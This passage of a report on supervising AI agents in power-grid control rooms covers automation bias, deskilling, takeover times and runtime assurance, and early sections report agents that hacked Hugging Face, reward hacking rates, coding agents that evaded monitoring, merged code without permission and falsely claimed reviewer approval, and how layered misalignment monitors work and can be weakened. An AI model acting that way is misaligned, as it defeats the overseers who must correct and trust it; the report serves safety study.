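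OpenAI had early warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents' traffic crashed the software store. Security staff rebuilt it, but those in charge of the response did not know about the message board. The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack as it happened. As at FirstEnergy, some employees had part of the information, but it did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

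OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. It believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but it is easier to recognise an attack after studying it than to catch a new one.

The incident is weak evidence that an agent in a control room would do the same. The agents had been told to hack, OpenAI had reduced their safeguards, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from a group that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers could make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer. A special-purpose controller like the one at Yokkaichi, which can only move two valves, cannot break into other systems.

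A utility might well give a language-model agent passwords, network access and an impossible task, such as relieving an overloaded line without interrupting any customer when no switching plan can do that. The agent needs a permitted way to report failure, and the utility should keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter.

### How often agents cheat

The Hugging Face agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents do this in ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines scores from the tracker with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

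| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent tasked with freeing up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent at a utility could similarly silence an alarm when its task is to reduce the number of active alarms.

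The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance, but small differences may mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself.

The 0.8% rate does not imply that the invented assistant, which makes 50 recommendations a day, would cheat 0.4 times a day, because the scenarios are not a sample of control-room work. The ranking also may not hold for other kinds of misconduct. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that an earlier Astra model carried out forbidden attacks more often than two of its predecessors. The institute had switched off some of the model's safeguards for the test. A buyer can use such figures to rule out the worst models,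 but still has to log what the chosen one does.

There is less evidence from real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 sessions in which agents wrote software, found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of sessions and misrepresented success in about another 2%. Some agents added code to a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception, but a list of incidents cannot show how common they are. These cases are a reason for the utility to take the record of each approval from the supervisor's screen and never from the agent's report.

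Rejecting a bad action may not stop other agents from repeating it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. It found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. A utility with several agents should therefore keep rejected actions out of the agents' shared records and store them where only staff can read them.

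### How OpenAI monitors its agents

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers. The lowest is a set of activation probes, which check a model's internal calculations for warning signs. Above it are a model that reviews the agents' activity, an agent that investigates and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. An arrangement like this can apply the least resource-intensive checks widely and reserve the more intensive ones for suspicious cases.

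OpenAI tests its monitoring system for internal agents on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and asks people to try to defeat the system. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found several new weaknesses in the version in use on 21 July 2026, before OpenAI had completed its changes.

Monitoring single actions can miss a harmful sequence. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because it had failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company then added monitoring of entire tasks. A control room also needs to monitor sequences of actions, because three switching actions that are each permitted could together cut off a hospital.

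Monitoring can also become less reliable if developers use its alerts to train the model. A model penalised for every alert may learn to avoid the alerts instead of the behaviour they are meant to detect. A utility that reports alerts to its vendor should therefore ask how the vendor will use them, and keep some of its checks private from the vendor.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, because staff pause the activity if they are still unsure. But a breaker moves in a fraction of a second, and a crew working on the line could be killed well within the 30 minutes. Where an AI can operate equipment, the pause has to come before the investigation.

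## How well people supervise automated systems

Alarms, records and drills help only if someone can judge what they mean and act on them. For decades, psychologists and engineers have studied people who supervise machines, mostly in cockpits, process plants and laboratories. Their findings give some idea of whether the supervisor in the invented control room could catch 90% of unsafe recommendations, and what might raise or lower that figure.

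### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers who consider people unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the rest to staff. The staff end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including rare emergencies, and little support for doing them.

Taking over in an emergency requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. The unpractised operator then cannot tell whether the original fault or the corrections are causing the swings. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. Whoever takes over must also know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge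 noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who suddenly has to take over cannot prepare in this way.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Making staff write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If the software uses more information than a person can, and works faster, a person cannot check its decisions step by step in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

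The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand. Bainbridge feared that later generations would lack their skills, and concluded that the people who supervise the most reliable systems may need the most training. In the invented control room, the supervisor now sees an unsafe recommendation every two days. If a better assistant made only one unsafe recommendation in 10,000, the supervisor would see one about every 200 days.

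### Stages and levels of automation

Bainbridge wrote about automation as a whole, but software can take over some parts of a task and leave others to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages.

| Stage | Example in a grid control room |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The software shows only the alarms that concern one substation |
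| Analysing information | It predicts that a line will overload in 20 minutes |
| Choosing an action | It recommends opening a particular breaker |
| Carrying out the action | It opens the breaker |

Each stage can have a different level of automation. When choosing an action, software at a low level lists several options for a person to consider. At a higher level, it carries out its own choice unless a person vetoes it, and at the highest level it decides alone. Parasuraman and colleagues would judge a design first by its effects on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then by the software's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

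Some engineers have found such scales of little use. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, report that several airlines defined strict levels of automation for their pilots and later dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that do not fit on one scale. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody did. A utility can still use the four stages as a checklist, since it may want much more help with analysis than with choosing what to do.

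### Following wrong advice and missing silent failures

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the software did not report it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment on both kinds that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students each made eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button when something needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this half that the map and gauges were always right but that the aid could be wrong. In 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, stayed silent six times and gave wrong advice six times.

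| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
| 6 that the aid missed | 2.4 missed (41%) | 0.2 missed (3%) |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 3.9 wrong instructions followed (65%) | No instructions to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

Students who used the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. Their overall score was higher, so a manager who looked only at the total would have bought the aid. But it did more harm than good if a mistake on one of those 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary one. Restoring power to a line where people are working, for example, is far more than 1.8 times as harmful as responding slowly to a routine alarm.

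Students with the aid thought it announced only 81% of events, when it really announced 94%. They followed it even though they underestimated it, so blind faith does not explain these results. But students who thought the aid made more mistakes tended to make fewer themselves.

Pilots have made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, yet they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. In an experiment by other researchers, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those using paper checklists.

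Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots also tended to "remember" signs that had not been there when they explained their decisions. A utility therefore cannot find out how its supervisors check recommendations just by asking them.

If the hypothetical supervisor followed unsafe recommendations as often as the students followed wrong instructions (65% of the time), 0.325 unsafe actions would take effect each day, or about one every three days instead of one every 20. A trained supervisor should do better. The students were novices, and they had little time to check because a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if they did nothing. But the pilots were professionals, so training alone does not guarantee a catch rate of 90%.

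### Whether more automation makes failures worse

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that more automation helps when it works and hurts when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The idea is based on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

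The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment twice, by how much was automated and by how well people did. It then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated.

| What the experiments measured | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | −0.34 |
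| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | −0.24 |

Six of the experiments compared software that only analysed information with software that also chose an action. In these, the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. This gives some reason to let an assistant describe the state of the grid and leave the choice of action to the supervisor, but the −0.90 is much less certain than it looks because only two of the six experiments seem to have tested people after a failure. The method also counts only whether a difference was statistically significant and ignores its size.

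The bigger weakness is that most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. In the one with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no measurable effect, even on performance after a failure. The other three did not test performance after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then looked for the effect among expert staff in a full-scale nuclear control room simulator and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The effect remains fairly well supported for novices doing simple tasks but unproven for experts. Experts may cope better because they understand the process, or the experiments may have been too few and too small to detect the harm.

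Evidence on how such experts work with current AI is even harder to find. The European project AI4REALNET is developing AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. A related paper, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), draws on earlier research in all three fields but does not report a trial with working staff. For now, a utility would learn more from a few weeks of its own simulator sessions than from the published experiments.

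### Loss of skill

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight them on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

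The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies performed before the AI was introduced with 648 performed without AI after it had come into regular use. According to The Decoder, 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed them. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the decline, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The decline remained after the researchers allowed for the patients' age and sex. They told GI & Hepatology News that the decline surprised them because each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

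The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the decline. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, and that the heavier workload might be responsible. Doctors may also have tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, in which case the examinations without AI would have found fewer adenomas even if the doctors were as skilled as before.

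The decline may also reflect reduced attention more than lost skill. A doctor used to seeing growths highlighted might search less carefully when nothing is highlighted, but could still recognise an adenoma. A warning before each examination might restore attention, while lost skill needs practice.

The study gives a utility reason to measure how well its staff work unaided before it introduces an assistant. Without that baseline, the utility could not tell later whether its staff had got worse.

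### Dividing supervision between several people

One person cannot watch every recommendation and also notice slow changes across a whole service. Gaube and colleagues use air traffic control to illustrate how to divide the job. In their example, the AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warns of possible collisions and recommends new flight paths.

| Who | What they watch | What they can do |
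|---|---|---|
| Front-line controller | Predictions and warnings for aircraft in one sector of airspace | Accept, change or reject a recommendation, check with the pilot, or return to manual procedures |
| Shift supervisor | Workload and system behaviour across several sectors | Split a busy sector, merge quiet ones or switch off a faulty tool |
| Engineers and experienced controllers | Logged decisions and patterns of error | Find the cause, then correct or retrain the system |
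| Compliance officers | Audits and incident reports | Demand evidence or suspend a system |

Despite the job titles, the front-line controller supervises the AI's individual outputs, and the shift supervisor mainly makes sure that controllers have enough time to do so. In the invented control room, the supervisor at the desk would judge each recommendation, and a shift manager would watch how many recommendations arrived each hour and move some to a second desk if necessary.

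Gaube and colleagues warn that this division can fail if it is unclear whether the controller or the shift supervisor should act. They found a similar risk in another example, a hiring system whose two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The utility should therefore write down who may switch off the assistant, and let either person do it without asking the other. The air traffic example shows what an organisation needs to decide, but not whether the division catches more errors, because the researchers did not test the division in a control centre.

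### How well the remedies work

Skitka's group tested several simple remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Students who received the usual training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those taught about automation bias followed 2.59, or 43%, but were no better at noticing the events that the aid missed. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one.

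A second crew member did not help either, so a utility may not be able to fix a low catch rate by adding a reviewer. People who share a task often make less effort. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. Two reviewers who would each catch 90% of unsafe recommendations alone may therefore miss more than the 1% expected if they worked independently. They may do better if neither can see the other's decision, but the utility would need to test that.

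Some designers ask people to form their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. This should make it harder to approve a recommendation without thinking, and it keeps skills in use. However, the health workers in the Nigerian study wrote their own care plan first and still hardly filtered the language model's advice. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so the workers might have done even worse had they seen it first. Checking also takes time. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which computer help made performance worse, because people still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. A utility could require a prior judgment only for switching that would be dangerous to get wrong.

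Showing uncertainty might direct a supervisor's attention to the doubtful cases. A general warning is unlikely to be enough, because the students in Skitka's study already knew that their aid made mistakes. The supervisor needs to know which recommendations are doubtful, and the displayed confidence scores have to be calibrated. If the scores are highest when the assistant relies on an out-of-date work permit, they will draw the supervisor's attention away from the most dangerous recommendations.

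Explanations have a mixed record, and Gaube and colleagues conclude from earlier research that they do not guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested displays that showed staff what the automation was doing, and found that they helped with automation of individual components. A further experiment did not find the same benefit for automation that carried out whole procedures, which is closer to what an AI agent does. A fluent explanation from a language model may even make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Showing the evidence itself on the screen, such as the work permit and its time of issue, would be more useful because the supervisor could check it.

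Regular manual work is the remedy that follows most directly from Bainbridge's argument. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. But the Polish endoscopists still did nearly half of their later colonoscopies (648 of 1,382) without AI, so if AI did cause their decline, manual work alone may not be enough to prevent such declines. Practice probably also needs feedback. In the invented control room, supervisors could work out five of the 50 daily switching decisions without the assistant, then compare their answers with its recommendations and discuss the differences with an engineer. Planted errors would give them practice at spotting bad advice, although Bainbridge warned that artificially frequent failures can make staff distrust a system.

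Limits on workload have to apply to the busiest hour. If a review takes 90 seconds, 50 recommendations spread over a day take 75 minutes. If 30 of them arrive during one hour of a storm, reviewing them takes 45 minutes and leaves 15 minutes for managing the storm. Managers can also undermine a limit by rewarding speed. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can encourage staff to accept AI outputs quickly instead of examining them.

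Making people feel accountable may help them supervise automation better, but it seems unclear how to do this. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. When the researchers tried to create that feeling by making pilots accountable, performance did not change significantly.

### Whether to remove the person

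Given how much people miss and how weak the remedies are, it may seem better to do without human supervisors, and Skitka's first experiment offers some support for this. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, and the students who used it got 88.7 right. They corrected between five and six of its 12 failures but made about five mistakes on events where it had been right. A machine that carried out the aid's instructions would have done almost as well without the students.

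The usual reply is that people can handle situations the designers did not foresee. Skitka told Aviation Today in 2000, "You cannot program for every possible contingency." The argument is weaker now because AI can handle many situations that nobody programmed it for. But AI still makes errors in unfamiliar conditions. In the 2020 power network competition, for example, all the agents failed in the same nine weeks. People can fail too, particularly if they are out of practice. A utility can test which does better by giving its staff and the AI the same unfamiliar faults in a simulator.

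Removing the supervisor would not remove human error either. Bainbridge pointed out that designers' mistakes can be a major source of operating problems, and a person at the desk may be the only one in a position to notice them. A supervisor doesn't need to be very good to be worth having. Without review, the invented assistant would cause 0.5 unsafe actions a day, so a supervisor who caught only 35% of them would prevent about 64 a year. The utility has to weigh this benefit against the harm from good recommendations that the supervisor rejects or delays.

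The case for removing people is strongest for tasks like controlling a fuel injector pump. It is much weaker for grid switching, where safety depends on whether a repair crew has left the line, and the crew may have told the control room by telephone.

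## Keeping people in charge when time is short

Even a skilled and attentive supervisor cannot help if the harm happens before they can respond. The time budget of a problem is the time between its first detectable sign and the last moment at which an intervention still prevents harm. A person can deal with the problem only if five steps fit within that time:

*time to detect + notify + understand + decide + act ≤ time budget*

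In the invented control room, the five steps take 220 seconds.

| Step | Seconds (invented) | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect: software recognises the first sign | 10 | More frequent measurements |
| Notify: a warning reaches the supervisor | 10 | One clear alarm instead of dozens |
| Understand: the supervisor works out what is wrong | 60 | A display that shows the cause and the affected lines |
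| Decide: the supervisor chooses a response | 110 | Plans that staff agreed on beforehand |
| Act: the supervisor sends the command | 30 | A command that is ready to send |

The supervisor needs more time here than the 90 seconds of a routine review to understand and decide, because they first have to find out what has gone wrong.

An overloaded power line heats up gradually. If the utility can tolerate an overload for 15 minutes (900 seconds), the supervisor has 680 seconds to spare. A voltage collapse, however, can be over within seconds. Even if faster software cut the other three steps to zero, the supervisor would still need 170 seconds to understand and decide, which is too long to stop a collapse that fast.

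The spare time also runs out quickly when several problems arrive together. Suppose a storm overloads five lines at once. The software can detect and announce all five within 20 seconds, but the supervisor deals with them one at a time, taking 200 seconds for each. The supervisor finishes the fourth after 820 seconds and the fifth after 1,020, two minutes too late. As with limits on workload, a utility should apply this test to its busiest hour as well as to a single fault.

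### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid companies, brought together 49 experts, who concluded in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) that the voltage had risen too high and too fast.

Equipment on a grid can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating-current flow that moves back and forth without delivering energy. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Relays then disconnected generators to protect them from the high voltage. Each disconnected generator stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further at other plants.

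The table combines times from ENTSO-E and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* with the progress the invented supervisor would have made if the first sign came at 12:32:00.

| Time | What happened on the grid | The invented supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points | Has no warning yet |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it | Is working out what is wrong |
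| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz | Is still working it out |
| 12:33:17–18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several regions | Is still working it out |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | Is one second from understanding the problem |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | Has begun to consider a response |
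| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses | Needs another 106 seconds to decide |

Real staff may be much quicker than the invented supervisor, but they could not have acted in time. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) cites the panel's conclusion that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only automatic voltage control could have limited the rise.

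Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage but were not connected. Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb reactive power, and Spanish staff connect them by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of their capacity was in use. Staff had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was low, and had no time to reconnect them. The panel recommends switching them automatically.

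Automation also failed to stop the collapse. Both countries' emergency systems cut off customers as designed, but their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) explains that cutting demand can make matters worse when the grid's voltage is too high.

AI does not appear in ENTSO-E's simplified diagram of the root causes or in the summary of causes in its *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). But a person whose job was to approve an AI's voltage corrections would have had just as little time. The panel did not assign blame, and Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, responded that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026).

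People had much more time before the final minute. ENTSO-E dates the first significant voltage swings to 10:30, two hours before the collapse, and EPRI found that voltages in several places entered the emergency range that morning. Staff also had several minutes to respond when power swung back and forth across the grid shortly after 12:00 and again around 12:20. They reduced exports and switched in 11 power lines. According to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), the extra lines helped to calm the swings but worsened the overvoltage, so having enough time to act did not guarantee that an action was safe in every respect.

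A control room could use the earlier hours to make sure enough fast equipment is ready. Albustami and colleagues developed a method to calculate how much it needs. The method compares how long each relay waits before disconnecting a plant with how fast the available equipment can lower the voltage there. They assume the fastest electronic devices respond in 20 milliseconds and manually switched reactors in 30 seconds.

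In simulations of four grids, the available equipment could protect every plant if the relays waited at least 0.16 seconds before disconnecting a plant. If they waited 0.02 seconds or less, there were 6 to 15 cases per grid in which only action before the fault could help. Across 108 simulated faults, relays disconnected plants 1,363 times without intervention and never when the equipment followed the calculated plan. However, the simulations covered only two seconds after each fault, and a small error in the measured voltage can greatly change how much equipment the grid needs.

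### How long people take to take over

Researchers have measured takeovers in great detail in partly automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies, almost all done in driving simulators. It defines takeover time as the time from a request or a critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The table adds figures from *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) and *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017).

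| Situation | Takeover time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Drivers brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appears | Average 0.87, standard deviation 0.24 |
| 520 average times from the 129 studies | From 0.69 to 19.79, with an overall average of 2.72 |
| Drivers take over when nothing is urgent | From 1.9 to 25.7 |
| Drivers receive a 60-second countdown | Average 19.8, standard deviation 9.3 |

Drivers with a 60-second countdown have little reason to hurry, so their times partly show how long they chose to take. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took over in an average of 1.14 seconds when they had 3 seconds to do so, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. A relaxed drill may therefore overstate how long a supervisor needs. But drivers under time pressure tend to overreact, so they may respond quickly but badly.

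Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner if the request came as a sound or vibration, and if they had already taken over once in the same experiment. They were slower if they were holding a device or looking at something else. These findings favour audible alarms and regular drills in control rooms too.

Drivers' takeover times do not apply to grid supervisors, because a driver can look up and see the road, while a supervisor has to work out the state of a grid from several screens. The spread of the times is more likely to apply, and it matters for safety. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a few take far longer, so the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) advises car designers to plan for the whole range instead of the average.

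In the countdown experiment, the standard deviation was nearly half the average. If the invented supervisor's response time, which averages 220 seconds, varied as much, a slow response (two standard deviations above the average) would take about 430 seconds, which is still shorter than the 15-minute overload. But the supervisor would miss a five-minute limit about one time in five, even though the average is below it. The sample-size rule for tests without failures requires 59 successful drills in a row to support a claim that at least 95% of responses are fast enough.

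Taking control is also only the start of the recovery. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the driver-assistance system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the car came closer to a collision in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before, measured by the time left before impact at current speeds. A control room test should therefore measure the time until the line load is back to normal, rather than until the supervisor first touches the mouse.

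Liang and colleagues propose setting the time budget in a car to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. They warn against making the buffer too large, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. In a control room, the physics of the fault sets the time budget, so a utility can only choose how early to warn the supervisor and which decisions to leave to them.

### Four ways to divide authority

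An infrastructure operator can divide authority between an AI and its supervisor in four main ways. The table matches them to time budgets in the invented control room and to the four modes of oversight in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* by Sharma and Pursiainen (2026).

| Arrangement | What happens if nobody responds | Suitable time budget | Oversight mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Nothing | More than about seven minutes, to allow for slow responses | Human in the loop |
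| The AI waits for a set time, during which a person can veto the action | The AI acts when the time is up | Also more than about seven minutes, where doing nothing is the greater danger | Human on the loop |
| The AI acts within operating limits that people approved beforehand | The AI acts at once, but only within the limits | Seconds to minutes | Human on the loop |
| The AI acts alone and people review the records afterwards | The AI acts at once | Milliseconds to seconds | Human out of the loop |

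In Sharma and Pursiainen's fourth mode, human in command, people set the AI's goals and safety limits and specify when it must refer decisions to them. This mode can apply to every row. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend it for crises that need political or ethical judgement.

A veto doesn't save the supervisor time, because they need as long to veto an action sensibly as to approve it. If the invented assistant waited only 60 seconds before it acted, the supervisor would still be working out the problem and could rarely use the veto sensibly. Under a veto, unlike an approval, an action also goes ahead when the supervisor is too busy to review it. If they didn't look at a fifth of the recommendations before the delay ended, their catch rate would fall from 90% to 72%, and an unsafe action would take effect about once a week (50 × 0.01 × 0.28 = 0.14 a day) instead of once every 20 days.

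The utility should therefore decide, for each type of action, whether the assistant may go ahead if nobody responds. The assistant should not restore power to a line where people may be working unless someone approves it. But if nobody responds, it can reasonably reduce the load on a line that will otherwise fail.

Sharma and Pursiainen reserve human approval for decisions with serious consequences, and full automation for tasks where people are too slow, such as balancing load within milliseconds. But stopping a voltage collapse fits both descriptions. They accept full automation for preventing cascading electrical failures if the system's design and safeguards ensure safety. This seems right, because waiting for approval would make the response too late. People can still exercise authority by approving the operating limits in advance, when they have weeks to study them. Sharma and Pursiainen's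 scheme is conceptual, and they did not test whether it prevents accidents.

One AI system can work under several arrangements. The invented assistant might connect shunt reactors by itself when the voltage passes a set value, but need approval for any switching near a repair crew. The limits should also cover sequences of actions, for example by requiring approval after three automatic actions in ten minutes.

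### Runtime assurance

If an AI acts within seconds, a person cannot check whether each action stays within the limits, so a machine must. In runtime assurance, a complicated controller may run a process only while a simple, verified backup could still take over safely. The best-known version is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Sha later gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controls use sophisticated software, while a simpler backup follows the control rules of the older 747.

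With an AI as the complicated controller, the design works as follows:

1. The AI proposes an action, such as opening a valve further.
2. A simple checker predicts the worst state that the process could reach before the next check if the action goes ahead.
3. The checker works out whether the backup could still keep the process safe from that state.
4. If it could, the action takes effect. If not, the checker blocks the action and the backup takes over.
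5. The backup stays in control until the process is well within its limits and a supervisor returns control to the AI.

This design spares engineers from having to prove that the AI is safe, which current methods cannot do for a large language model. They need to verify only the checker, the backup and the switch between them. This is feasible only if all three are simple, so a second language model is a poor choice of checker.

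A water tank is an easy example. Its level must not exceed 10 metres. With the inlet valve open, the water rises by at most 0.2 metres a minute. The valve takes 2 minutes to close, and the level sensor may be wrong by 0.1 metres. The backup must therefore start closing the valve at a reading of

*10 − (0.2 × 2) − 0.1 = 9.5 metres*

When the sensor reads 9.5 metres, the true level could be 9.6 metres, and the water could rise another 0.4 metres while the valve closes, reaching the 10-metre limit. If the checker reads the sensor only once a minute, the water could rise another 0.2 metres between readings, so the backup would have to act at a reading of 9.3 metres. An AI filling the tank overnight to save on electricity could operate freely below that reading.

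The tank example also shows how to combine a backup with a human decision. Suppose the supervisor should have a chance to solve the problem first and needs the usual 220 seconds. The water can rise by 0.73 metres in that time, so with continuous readings the warning has to come at about 8.77 metres. The backup then closes the valve at 9.5 metres only if the supervisor has not responded in time, for example because they are dealing with something else.

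This arrangement can fail if the checker has the wrong model of the process. Suppose the water company connects a second pump, so the water can rise by 0.3 metres a minute. If nobody updates the checker, the level could reach 10.2 metres before the valve has closed. A sensor stuck at 8 metres would be worse, because the backup would never act. The operator therefore has to monitor both the AI and the checker for drift, and should give the backup a separate sensor.

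Some processes also have no safe state that the backup can switch to. Closing the inlet protects the tank, but during a long drought or a large fire it could leave a town without water. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a grid company cannot make a grid safe by turning it off when hospitals depend on it. Engineers then have to decide which partial service the backup should maintain and for how long.

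Backups can also work against each other. The overvoltage relays in Spain were simple automatic devices that protected each plant by disconnecting it when its voltage was too high. But each disconnection raised the voltage elsewhere, so the relays together helped to bring down the grid. The panel also found that some relays acted sooner than the rules allowed. An operator therefore has to test its backups together in a simulation of the whole system, because checking each relay against its own limits would not have revealed the cascade.

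### The Überlingen collision

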